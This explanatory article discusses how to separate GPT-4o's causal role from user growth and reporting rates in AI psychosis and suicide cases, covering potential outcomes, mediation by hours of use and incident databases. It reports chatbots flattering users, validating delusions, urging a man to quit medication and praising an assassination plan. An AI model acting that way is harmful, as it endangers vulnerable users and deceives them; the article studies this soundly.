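# Separating a model's causal role from exposure effects in AI harm incidents

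## The GPT-4o dispute and what it asks

In 2025 journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers began to describe people who had become delusional, or had killed themselves, after long conversations with AI chatbots. Most of the widely reported cases involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. Until August of that year, its default model, the one users got unless they chose another, was GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering people, and it was used by hundreds of millions of them. Either fact could produce a cluster of reports. The same puzzle arises whenever reports of harm gather around a very popular AI system, because the system may be more harmful than others or may just be more widely used.

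The delusional cases are informally called "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines this as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI, and notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis. Newspapers also used the term "ChatGPT psychosis", though *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) lists well-known cases from other products. One man set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after his Replika companion praised the plan. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after intensive use of Character.AI. Both cases predate GPT-4o, so harm of this general kind can occur without that model.

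Nobody had a proper count of cases. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites an early review by Morrin and colleagues that found 17 possible cases in the media, with no clinical validation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) later gathered 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 68.1% of which involved ChatGPT. Eighty-six reports dated the start of the harm, mostly to the second and third quarters of 2025, around GPT-4o's last months as the default. Whether 68.1% is high depends on ChatGPT's share of all chatbot use. If that share was also about two thirds, the figure is what one would expect from a chatbot of average harmfulness.

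### Two readings of the same reports

Those who blame the model point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interest. They argue that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, and that users like to hear they are right, so a person at the start of a delusion could get articulate agreement with it at any hour. Four former US government technologists present evidence for this view in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), with examples from the press. In one, ChatGPT urged a man who suspected he was living in a false reality to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. Families suing OpenAI also blame the product. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, and Tech Justice Law (2026)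 announced three more suits in October 2026.

The rival view starts from base rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a given year. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year, or roughly 2,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would be typing their thoughts into ChatGPT as they fell ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a version of this argument, saying that distress exists in every society, so a growing user base brings more of it into conversations.

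In *AI Psychosis?*, Halassa reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Drawing on clinical experience, he suggests that chatbots amplify people's existing vulnerabilities, much as diaries and online forums did before them. Alarming coverage may then lead some people to attribute their distress to an AI. He concedes that some documented cases involve people with no apparent psychiatric history, which would count against his account if the pattern held up.

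The two views are compatible, and OpenAI has lent support to both. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, and months later it wrote about its growing user base. A flattering model with 500 million users could have done real harm and also been blamed for much illness that would have happened anyway. The disagreement is about how much of the illness the model caused.

### GPT-4o from release to retirement

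Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated from OpenAI's records that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model except the original. ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled in that time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, reported the company's figure of 200 million for August 2024, twice that of the previous November. Fortune (2025) reported 400 million for February 2025, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million for that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* extends these figures into 2026.

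| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Weekly users around then | Source of the user figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, the new default | 100 million (November 2023) to 200 million (August 2024) | Willison |
| 10 April 2025 | Memory begins to draw on all past conversations, for paying users | 400 million (February 2025) | Fortune |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdraws it | 500 million | Georgetown Law |
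| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default; GPT-4o disappears, then returns within days for paying users | 700 million | OpenAI |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 for conversations with people in distress | 800 million | The Next Web |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 900 million | The Next Web |

The user figures are less precise than they look. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an interviewer that about a tenth of the world used the company's systems a lot, which Fortune converted to about 800 million people. Within weeks, a company blog post gave a figure of 500 million weekly users.

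ChatGPT changed twice that April, two weeks apart, and the changes are easy to confuse. On the 10th, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it began to draw on a subscriber's whole chat history instead of only a list of saved facts. Free users got a lighter version on 3 June. On the 24th, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause, because it helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Trials on a small group of users had looked good. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports, after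 the full release, that the model supported outright delusions. OpenAI patched the problem late on Sunday the 27th and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

The notorious version was in full service for about four days out of 451, so it cannot account for a year of case reports. Anyone who holds GPT-4o responsible for the wider wave has to include the versions before and after it. The technologists at Georgetown Law say that sycophancy was a problem before the update and continued after the rollback, but they say this about the whole industry. That supports the claim that GPT-4o did harm, but weakens the claim that it was exceptional.

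When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, thousands of users protested within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts and found attachment to GPT-4o as a companion in about 27%. OpenAI brought the model back as an option, and OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had preferred its warmth and conversational style. From then on, people had to choose GPT-4o to use it in ChatGPT, and few did. Just over 5% of weekly users were paying subscribers in early 2026, according to figures in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which is at most about 900,000 people even if all 900 million weekly users are counted.

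### What a count of reports is made of

A count of reports is the product of three numbers:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in users, messages, hours or at-risk conversations. Harm per exposure is the number of harms divided by that amount. The reporting rate is the share of harms that reach a newspaper, clinic, court or database.

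Suppose a chatbot has 400 million users, 5 in every million come to harm over some period, and one harm in 100 is reported. That makes 2,000 harms and 20 reports. Reports would double to 40 if the number of users, the rate of harm per user, or the reporting rate doubled. They would also double if all three rose by about 26%, which might go unnoticed in each. Only a rise in harm per user could mean that the model has got worse, and even that may be because more vulnerable people have started to use it.

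All three may well have risen in 2025. The number of weekly users doubled between February and October. OpenAI said in May that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, so opportunities for harm may have grown even faster than the number of users. The reporting rate probably rose too, because once the press had named the phenomenon, worried families could search for it and find a reporter to contact. The sycophantic update, and perhaps ChatGPT's expanded memory, could have increased harm per exposure over the same months.

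The choice of unit also matters. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* puts the share of users at roughly 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. That figure is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of victims, because it includes anyone who showed signs, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to them. OpenAI also warned that detecting something so rare produces false positives. GPT-5 was the default model at the time, so the estimate does not give a rate for GPT-4o.

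User growth alone does not easily explain why the onset dates in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* cluster in the middle of 2025. ChatGPT had more users at the end of 2025 than in the summer, and more again in early 2026, so if user numbers were the only cause, the number of new cases should have kept rising. The cluster is evidence that the model played a causal role, but it is weak evidence, because it rests on 86 dates, most of them second-hand, and harms that began later had less time to be noticed.

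### The model and the product around it

Naming "GPT-4o" as a cause is imprecise. A model is a trained network that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT is a product built around such models, and several of its other parts also affect what a user reads.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly without changing its name, so people who used it in June 2024 and people who used it a year later were talking to different systems. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention livelier use of emoji in January 2025 and a more "intuitive" feel in March.

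The system prompt is another layer, made up of the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's words. On 27 April, OpenAI changed this prompt as an emergency patch to soften the update's behaviour before it replaced the model itself. Memory is a separate layer. OpenAI had seen cases in which stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

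Routing, the automatic choice of which model answers, makes attribution harder still. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI began to send some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Wu notes that this applied whichever model the user had selected and that the switch could happen mid-chat. A subscriber who picked GPT-4o that autumn might therefore have got another model for the messages that mattered most. Free users had long been switched to a smaller model once they used up their GPT-4o allowance. By late October OpenAI had also changed the interface, adding reminders to take a break during long sessions and widening access to crisis hotlines.

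OpenAI is responsible for all of these parts, so distinguishing between them does not reduce its responsibility, but it does affect the remedy. If memory caused most of the harm, retiring GPT-4o while leaving memory switched on would do little to prevent more.

### Three causal questions, and a comparator for each

People who ask whether GPT-4o "caused" the harms may be asking whether it can cause such harm at all, how much harm it caused across all its users, or whether it caused a particular person's harm, and these questions can have different answers.

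A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication, together with evidence that the person stopped because of it, is strong evidence that the model can cause harm. Estimating how often this happens also requires knowing how many people would have come to harm anyway. Suppose researchers expect 1,000 breakdowns among a model's users over some period, and 1,200 occur. The model may account for about 200 of them, but nobody can identify which 200. On the simplest assumptions, each person who had a breakdown has a one in six chance of being among the extra cases. A court deciding one family's claim needs more than that fraction, and it may have the person's chats and medical history.

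These questions can't be answered without saying what the model is being compared with, which could be another model, an earlier version, or no chatbot at all. Halassa compares it with a diary or an online forum. OpenAI used two different comparisons in one announcement. Clinicians who reviewed difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The 65% improvement that the company estimated in live traffic was relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5, so it doesn't measure improvement over GPT-4o.

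The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. GPT-4o might be worse than GPT-5 but still better than no chatbot, if it helped more people than it harmed. Its users might also have been better off with no chatbot, even if GPT-4o was no worse than its rivals of early 2025.

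## How a model's effect is defined

Whichever comparator one chooses, nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with it. Epidemiologists have a notation for such unseen alternatives, called potential outcomes. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces it with a heart patient called Zeus, who receives a transplant and dies within five days. If he would have survived without the transplant, it caused his death. Another patient, Hera, also receives a transplant and survives, but she would have survived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her survival.

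### The same people under two models

The idea carries over to chatbots. Take two models, A and B, and a fixed period such as a week. For any person i, let Yᵢ(A) equal 1 if that person would come to harm during the week with model A, and 0 if not. Yᵢ(B) is the same thing for model B. Then

effect on person i = Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)

Model A's effect on a person, relative to model B, is 1 if A harms them and B would not have, −1 if B would have harmed them and A does not, and 0 if the two outcomes match. The effect is therefore 0 for someone who would have broken down with either model, even if their chats with A are disturbing to read.

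Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person in the same week, so researchers settle for an average over a population:

average effect = Pr[Y(A) = 1] − Pr[Y(B) = 1]

Here Pr[Y(A) = 1] is the share of the population that would come to harm if everyone in it used A, and Pr[Y(B) = 1] is the share if everyone used B. Dividing one share by the other, instead of subtracting, gives the effect as a ratio. Both measures compare the same people under A and under B. Comparing A's actual users with B's actual users gives the right answer only under conditions that mostly have not held during ChatGPT's history.

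The treatment in this definition is the model, not the conversation. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a polite chatbot or a rude one. A therapist who gets the rude chatbot soon calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Their conversations differ because of who they are, even though they were assigned the same chatbot. Randomising the chatbot therefore shows the effect of being given a rude chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation. Likewise, an experiment could measure what happens when GPT-4o answers people's messages, but without further assumptions it could not measure the effect of a sycophantic conversation, because the user helps to write it.

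### How vulnerability, use and harm are connected

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. The relevant variables here are the user's vulnerability, the model, the amount of use, the model's responses, harm, and reporting.

In the causal diagram, vulnerability has arrows to almost every other variable. An isolated or unwell person may prefer a particular model, may talk to it for longer, will type different things into it, and is more likely to come to harm whether or not they use it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely, and that loneliness predisposes people to use chatbots for longer and more often.

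A user's messages also affect the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested this with simulated users. It replaced the user's message from just before a conversation turned risky with a calmer version, and the chatbot's regenerated reply changed. Substituting a safer chatbot reply also made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. Neither experiment included human users, so they are evidence that a user's words change a chatbot's replies, but not that the replies change a person's beliefs.

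The model has an arrow to the responses, because different models answer the same message differently. The responses have one arrow to harm and another to the amount of use, since people may stay longer with a chatbot whose answers they like. Use also has an arrow to harm, because more hours mean more replies and perhaps less sleep. Harm has an arrow to reporting, and so does the model, since a reporter looking for ChatGPT cases will mostly find ChatGPT cases.

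Vulnerability is a confounder in this diagram. It affects both which model a person uses and whether that person comes to harm, so it can make a harmless model look dangerous. The amount of use is a mediator, a step through which the model causes some of its harm, but only if the model changes how much people use it.

### Whether an agreeable model lengthens use

OpenAI had some evidence that flattery brings users back. In spring 2025, the company tested several candidate versions of GPT-4o on groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the sycophantic April update. Because HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery, the test cannot show that flattery brought people back.

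Chat logs provide similar evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. This is only a correlation, and someone already attached to a chatbot might both write such messages and stay longer.

The evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic AI is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to divide an investment portfolio, sometimes after chatting with an ordinary AI model and sometimes after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference was statistically weak. In *Sycophantic AI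 makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

These results are consistent with each other if people like flattery only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. None of the studies measured whether GPT-4o made people at risk of psychosis talk for longer, and such people may respond differently from the average participant in an experiment about portfolios.

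### Why dividing by hours can hide harm

Dividing harms by the number of users correctly removes growth that has nothing to do with the model. People may also talk to a chatbot for longer because they have lost a job or because it is winter, and dividing by hours of use correctly removes that increase. But if an agreeable model keeps people talking for three hours instead of one, the model caused the two extra hours, and dividing by hours removes some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

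*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a harmless version of this problem, in an experiment that moved a block of links higher up Microsoft's MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%, because the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%. The same arithmetic could make a dangerous chatbot look like an improvement. If a new model tripled the hours people spent using it and increased harms by 74%, harm per hour would fall by 42%. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator separately, alongside the ratio.

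Researchers can safely compare people who spent similar hours on ChatGPT before model A arrived, because A cannot have caused that earlier use. Use after A arrived may well be an effect of A, so adjusting for it can hide part of the harm.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of replacing B with A includes everything that changes as a result, including how long people talk. The direct effect is the part that remains when use stays the same. To write these down, let H(A) be the hours a person would spend with model A, and H(B) the hours with model B. Let Y(A, h) be the outcome if the person used A for exactly h hours, and let E stand for the average over the population. Then

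total effect = E[Y(A, H(A))] − E[Y(B, H(B))]

direct effect at h hours = E[Y(A, h)] − E[Y(B, h)]

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference between total and direct effects with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A health service deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the aspirin. To decide whether to encourage aspirin, a doctor needs to compare the drug's direct effect with and without it.

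For chatbots, the total effect measures how many harms OpenAI would have avoided by keeping an earlier model. A regulator considering a one-hour daily limit would want the direct effect at that limit, which shows whether the choice of model would still affect the number of harms.

Pearl also defines a second kind of direct effect, for a manufacturer that wants to know whether its drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches. Patients would then take whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug, which varies from one person to another. The chatbot version is

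natural direct effect = E[Y(A, H(B))] − E[Y(B, H(B))]

Under this definition, each person uses model A for as long as they would have used model B. This suits a company that plans to keep model A but remove whatever makes people linger, such as a question at the end of every reply.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe one week with an older model, B, and a later week with its successor, A.

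| | Model B | Model A | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 400 million | 2 |
| Hours per user | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harms per million hours | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 450 | 4.5 |

Harms have risen 4.5-fold, which is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5. To find out how much of this rise A caused, we imagine that A's 400 million users had used B instead. We assume for now that they would have suffered harm at B's rate of 0.5 per million hours.

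If A caused the longer use, these people would have spent only 1 hour a week with B, and 200 of them would have been harmed. A's total effect is then a 2.25-fold rise in harms per user (450 ÷ 200), or 250 extra harms. If they would have talked for 1.5 hours a week anyway, B would have produced 300 harms, so A's effect is a 1.5-fold rise, or 150 extra harms. If A caused half of the increase in hours, its effect is a 1.8-fold rise.

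A newspaper that compared 450 harms with 100 would blame the model for harms that came from user growth. A company that published only harms per hour would report a 1.5-fold rise, which leaves out any harm the model caused by getting people to use it for longer. Some of the 200 million new users may also have joined because they liked model A. For them, B may be the wrong comparator, because without A they might not have used a chatbot.

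The direct effect is a 1.5-fold rise at any number of hours, but the number of extra harms depends on the hours chosen. If all 400 million people talk for 1 hour, A produces 300 harms and B produces 200, a difference of 100. At 1.5 hours the difference is 150. Pearl warns that unless effects add up, the result depends on the level at which one holds the mediator (here, hours) fixed.

Nobody can divide the 250 extra harms cleanly between worse replies and longer use. Worse replies alone would have added 100 harms, longer use alone would also have added 100, and the other 50 needed both. An expert witness could attribute 40% of the extra harm to the replies by leaving out those 50, and an opposing expert could attribute 60% by including them, without either making a mistake.

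### Where the arithmetic misleads

The example assumes that risk rises in proportion to hours. If risk instead rises with the square of the hours, and the two models' replies are equally risky, a person who talks for 1.5 hours instead of 1 runs 2.25 times the risk. Harms per million users then rise from 0.5 to 1.125, and harms per million hours rise from 0.5 to 0.75, the same figures as in the table. An analyst who divided by hours would wrongly conclude that A's replies were 50% more dangerous.

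Long conversations may carry extra risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after a lawsuit, OpenAI admitted its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. But as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, that study did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so unhappy people may have used it more.

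If risk does rise faster than hours, average hours become an unreliable guide to harm. Suppose one user in 20 goes from 1 hour a week to 11 while everyone else stays at 1. The average rises to 1.5 hours, but under the squared rule harms rise sevenfold, compared with 2.25-fold if everyone had gone to 1.5 hours. A model that greatly increases a few people's use could therefore cause far more harm than one that slightly increases everyone's, even if the average is the same.

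Harm can also rise less than proportionally with exposure. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, found that drivers who cover half as many miles as others have considerably more than half as many accidents, because they drive more on crowded city streets and less on motorways. Accidents per mile therefore exaggerate the danger posed by low-mileage groups such as teenagers and the elderly. Nobody yet knows how harm varies with chatbot use. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, think it may not even rise steadily, with benefits at moderate use and harm at the extremes.

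The example also assumes that the two models have similar users. Suppose that only vulnerable people come to harm, at a rate of 50 per million vulnerable users a week with either model. If 1% of B's users and 2.25% of A's users are vulnerable, harms per million users are again 0.5 and 1.125, even though the choice of model has no effect. Parikh and colleagues raise this problem for studies of teenagers, since those prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. The problem is smaller when a company moves everyone from one default model to another, because few people choose their model. It is serious for GPT-4o after August 2025, when only subscribers who had asked for it used it in ChatGPT.

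Prevented harms also complicate the count. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users credit chatbots with reducing their suicidal thoughts. If A caused the longer use in the table, it added a net 250 harms to the 200 that would have happened with B. A may have caused 250 harms and prevented none, or it may have caused all 450 and spared the 200 people who would have been harmed with B. The totals are consistent with both cases and everything in between. The net figure may be enough for a company choosing between the models, but not for a family trying to learn whether A caused one person's harm.

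### What it takes to estimate the effect

Researchers can estimate an average effect from people who happened to use different models, but only under certain assumptions. Hernán and Robins list three: exchangeability, positivity and consistency. To state them, let M be the model a person actually used, Y the outcome that followed, and L the characteristics researchers have measured, such as age and psychiatric history.

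Exchangeability means that, among people with the same L, those who used A and those who used B would have come to harm at the same rate if they had all used the same model. In symbols, Y(A) and Y(B) are independent of M, given L. A randomised trial achieves this by design. Without one, researchers have to assume that L includes everything important. They cannot check this, because they never see what would have happened to A's users with B. Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who, unknown to the investigators, prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers. A study of chatbots could go wrong in the same way if lonely people preferred the warmer model and nobody had measured loneliness.

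Positivity means that people of every relevant kind had some chance of using each model:

Pr[M = A | L] > 0 and Pr[M = B | L] > 0

The vertical bar means "among people with these characteristics". Hernán and Robins call it "silly" to run an experiment in which everyone receives the same treatment, because there would be nothing to compare. A universal default creates almost exactly that situation. In June 2025, a free user who opened ChatGPT got GPT-4o, whatever their age or state of mind. The chance of getting GPT-5 was zero, because OpenAI had not released it.

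Comparing June with, say, September, when GPT-5 was the default, would isolate the model's effect only if nothing else relevant had changed. The number of users, the press coverage and the product's other features were all changing too, so the date belongs in L. But including the date makes positivity fail, because nearly everyone had the same model within any one week. Time-series designs can address this only with an assumption about how harm would have changed without the switch. Comparing ChatGPT with a rival chatbot in the same week avoids that assumption, but the two products have different users, so exchangeability becomes doubtful.

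The comparison with no chatbot has the same weakness, because company logs contain no data on people who didn't use the chatbot. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Positivity did hold briefly in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI tested HH on some users while others had different versions. This was a proper comparison, and it showed the company which version brought people back. It did not show whether that version hurt them because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

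Consistency means that a person who used A had the outcome Y(A), or Y = Y(A) whenever M = A. This requires "model A" to refer to one specific version. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. A study that treats GPT-4o as a single model would therefore average over GG, HH and their milder predecessors, and a study that assumes the rollback restored a safe version would use a sycophantic model as its comparator.

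Parikh and colleagues add that a chatbot adapts to each user, so even a single version is a different treatment for everyone. A study can still define the treatment as access to the model and let the conversations vary. They also warn of interference, where one person's outcome depends on what other people used. Ratings from ChatGPT's users helped to train the April update, so some users' preference for flattery changed the model that everyone else received.

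Direct effects are harder to estimate than total effects, even with a randomised trial. Hernán and Robins use body weight to explain part of the difficulty. A man might gain 20 kilograms by exercising less or by eating more, and only one of these might kill him, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to have a single value. "The effect of GPT-4o with use held at one hour" is vague in the same way, because a hard cut-off might distress someone in crisis, while a gentle reminder to take a break might not.

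Researchers also generally can't estimate the natural direct effect if the treatment changes something that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome, as *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains. If a model's replies strengthen a user's delusion, for example, the delusion may both keep the user talking and lead to harm by other routes, such as stopping medication.

Hernán and Robins advise researchers to describe the trial they would ideally run, then ask how closely their data approximate it. For GPT-4o, researchers might randomly assign half of a group of adults who were using ChatGPT in March 2025 to GG and keep the rest on the previous version. They would then count psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts in each group for six months. If they analyzed everyone in their originally assigned group, regardless of how long each person talked to the model, the difference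 between the groups would estimate the total effect of GG.

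## Incident databases and the missing denominator

People who want to know whether AI harms are increasing usually turn to public lists of incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on contributors and human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated system run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both draw mainly on the news, and neither records how many people used each system. A rise in their counts may therefore come from more use, more harm per use or more reporting. According to TIME, AIID's count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 added more incidents than all of 2024, partly because of increased media coverage.

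### How a case enters each database

An AIID entry usually begins when someone reads a news article and submits it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 5,866 submissions to the database, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors send in stories they happen to come across, though some search for them.

An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that played a causal role, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They have to answer this counterfactual question from published sources. Atherton and McGregor stress that the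 database records allegations and does not adjudicate them.

If the story qualifies, the editor gives it an incident number, a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Later articles about the event go under the same number. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) covers the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, lists GPT-4o and ChatGPT as the systems involved, and has eight reports attached. Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so that update cannot have contributed to his death, although earlier versions of GPT-4o could have.

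AIM sorts news stories automatically, without an editor reading each one. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. GPT-4o mini discards those that look irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The two models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and AIM uses the most common label. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles. It also checks whether the new entry belongs with any of the ten most similar existing ones.

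The two methods produce very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, AIID had 1,460 incidents and AIM had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards.

### Why the model version is often missing

AIM labels its entries by industry, type of harm, people affected and the task the AI performed, but not by model. A version appears only if the summary mentions it. The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) mentions GPT-4o when describing a lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT convinced a college student he was a prophet. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) concerns Raine's death and refers only to ChatGPT, although AIID had listed GPT-4o for that case months earlier.

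The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a field for the system, but Atherton and McGregor give "ChatGPT" as an example of a specific enough entry. They also tell editors to use only what the source establishes, and a journalist may not know which version a person used. One AIID entry, about a man who had manic episodes after ChatGPT encouraged his theory of faster-than-light travel, lists only ChatGPT as the system. Another covers several people and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and "therapy chatbots", so a reader cannot tell from the tags which system affected whom.

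Filling the gaps with ChatGPT's default model on the date of each incident would assign nearly every ChatGPT case between May 2024 and August 2025 to GPT-4o. It would also give the wrong model for some subscribers. For instance, an AI Incident Database entry dated 2 November 2025 lists GPT-4o, when the default was GPT-5. And one date can't represent a long episode. Raine reportedly began using ChatGPT in late 2024 and was discussing suicide with it by January, so his conversations probably spanned several versions of GPT-4o.

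Using only entries that name a model version creates a different bias. Lawyers who allege a design defect have a reason to identify the model, so cases that reached court may be overrepresented.

### Duplicates, trend stories and delay

AIM gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Coverage of Raine's death is an example. An entry on his parents' lawsuit, the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), appeared on 27 August. Three days later, the OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025) combined a teenager's suicide that matches Raine's with an unrelated Connecticut case in which a man killed his mother and himself. The Connecticut case already had its own entry, the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia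 Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025).

The OECD's November entry, *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), includes an article about OpenAI's defence in a case over a 16-year-old's suicide and an apparently unrelated one about advertising in the American holiday shopping season. Including the entry from April 2026, five entries appear to come from two events.

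Some database entries don't report a specific event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* summarises studies from MIT and Stanford, yet AIM counts it as an incident. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. Journalists write more stories of this kind once a subject becomes popular, so these entries inflate the count most when publicity is already increasing it.

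Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, screened AIM's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across AIID, AIM and a third database. They treated a harmful episode and any later lawsuit as one incident. Their combined list had 9,001 incidents up to September 2026, fewer than AIM alone had contained before the screening and merging. They also matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved. For 865 of these, they found no date for the start of the harm and used the date listed in the database instead.

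When an incident is recorded late, readers may attribute the harm to the wrong model. AIID added Raine's case 137 days after his death, by which time GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. The delay varies by subject. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in AIID, but a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. If a chatbot case from mid-March 2025 took 170 days to be added, it would appear at the start of September and look like an early failure of GPT-5.

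Most harms never reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it within scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. If publicity then led every family to check the chat logs, so that all cases passed the second filter, the count would double without any additional harm.

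### How media counts compared with compulsory reports

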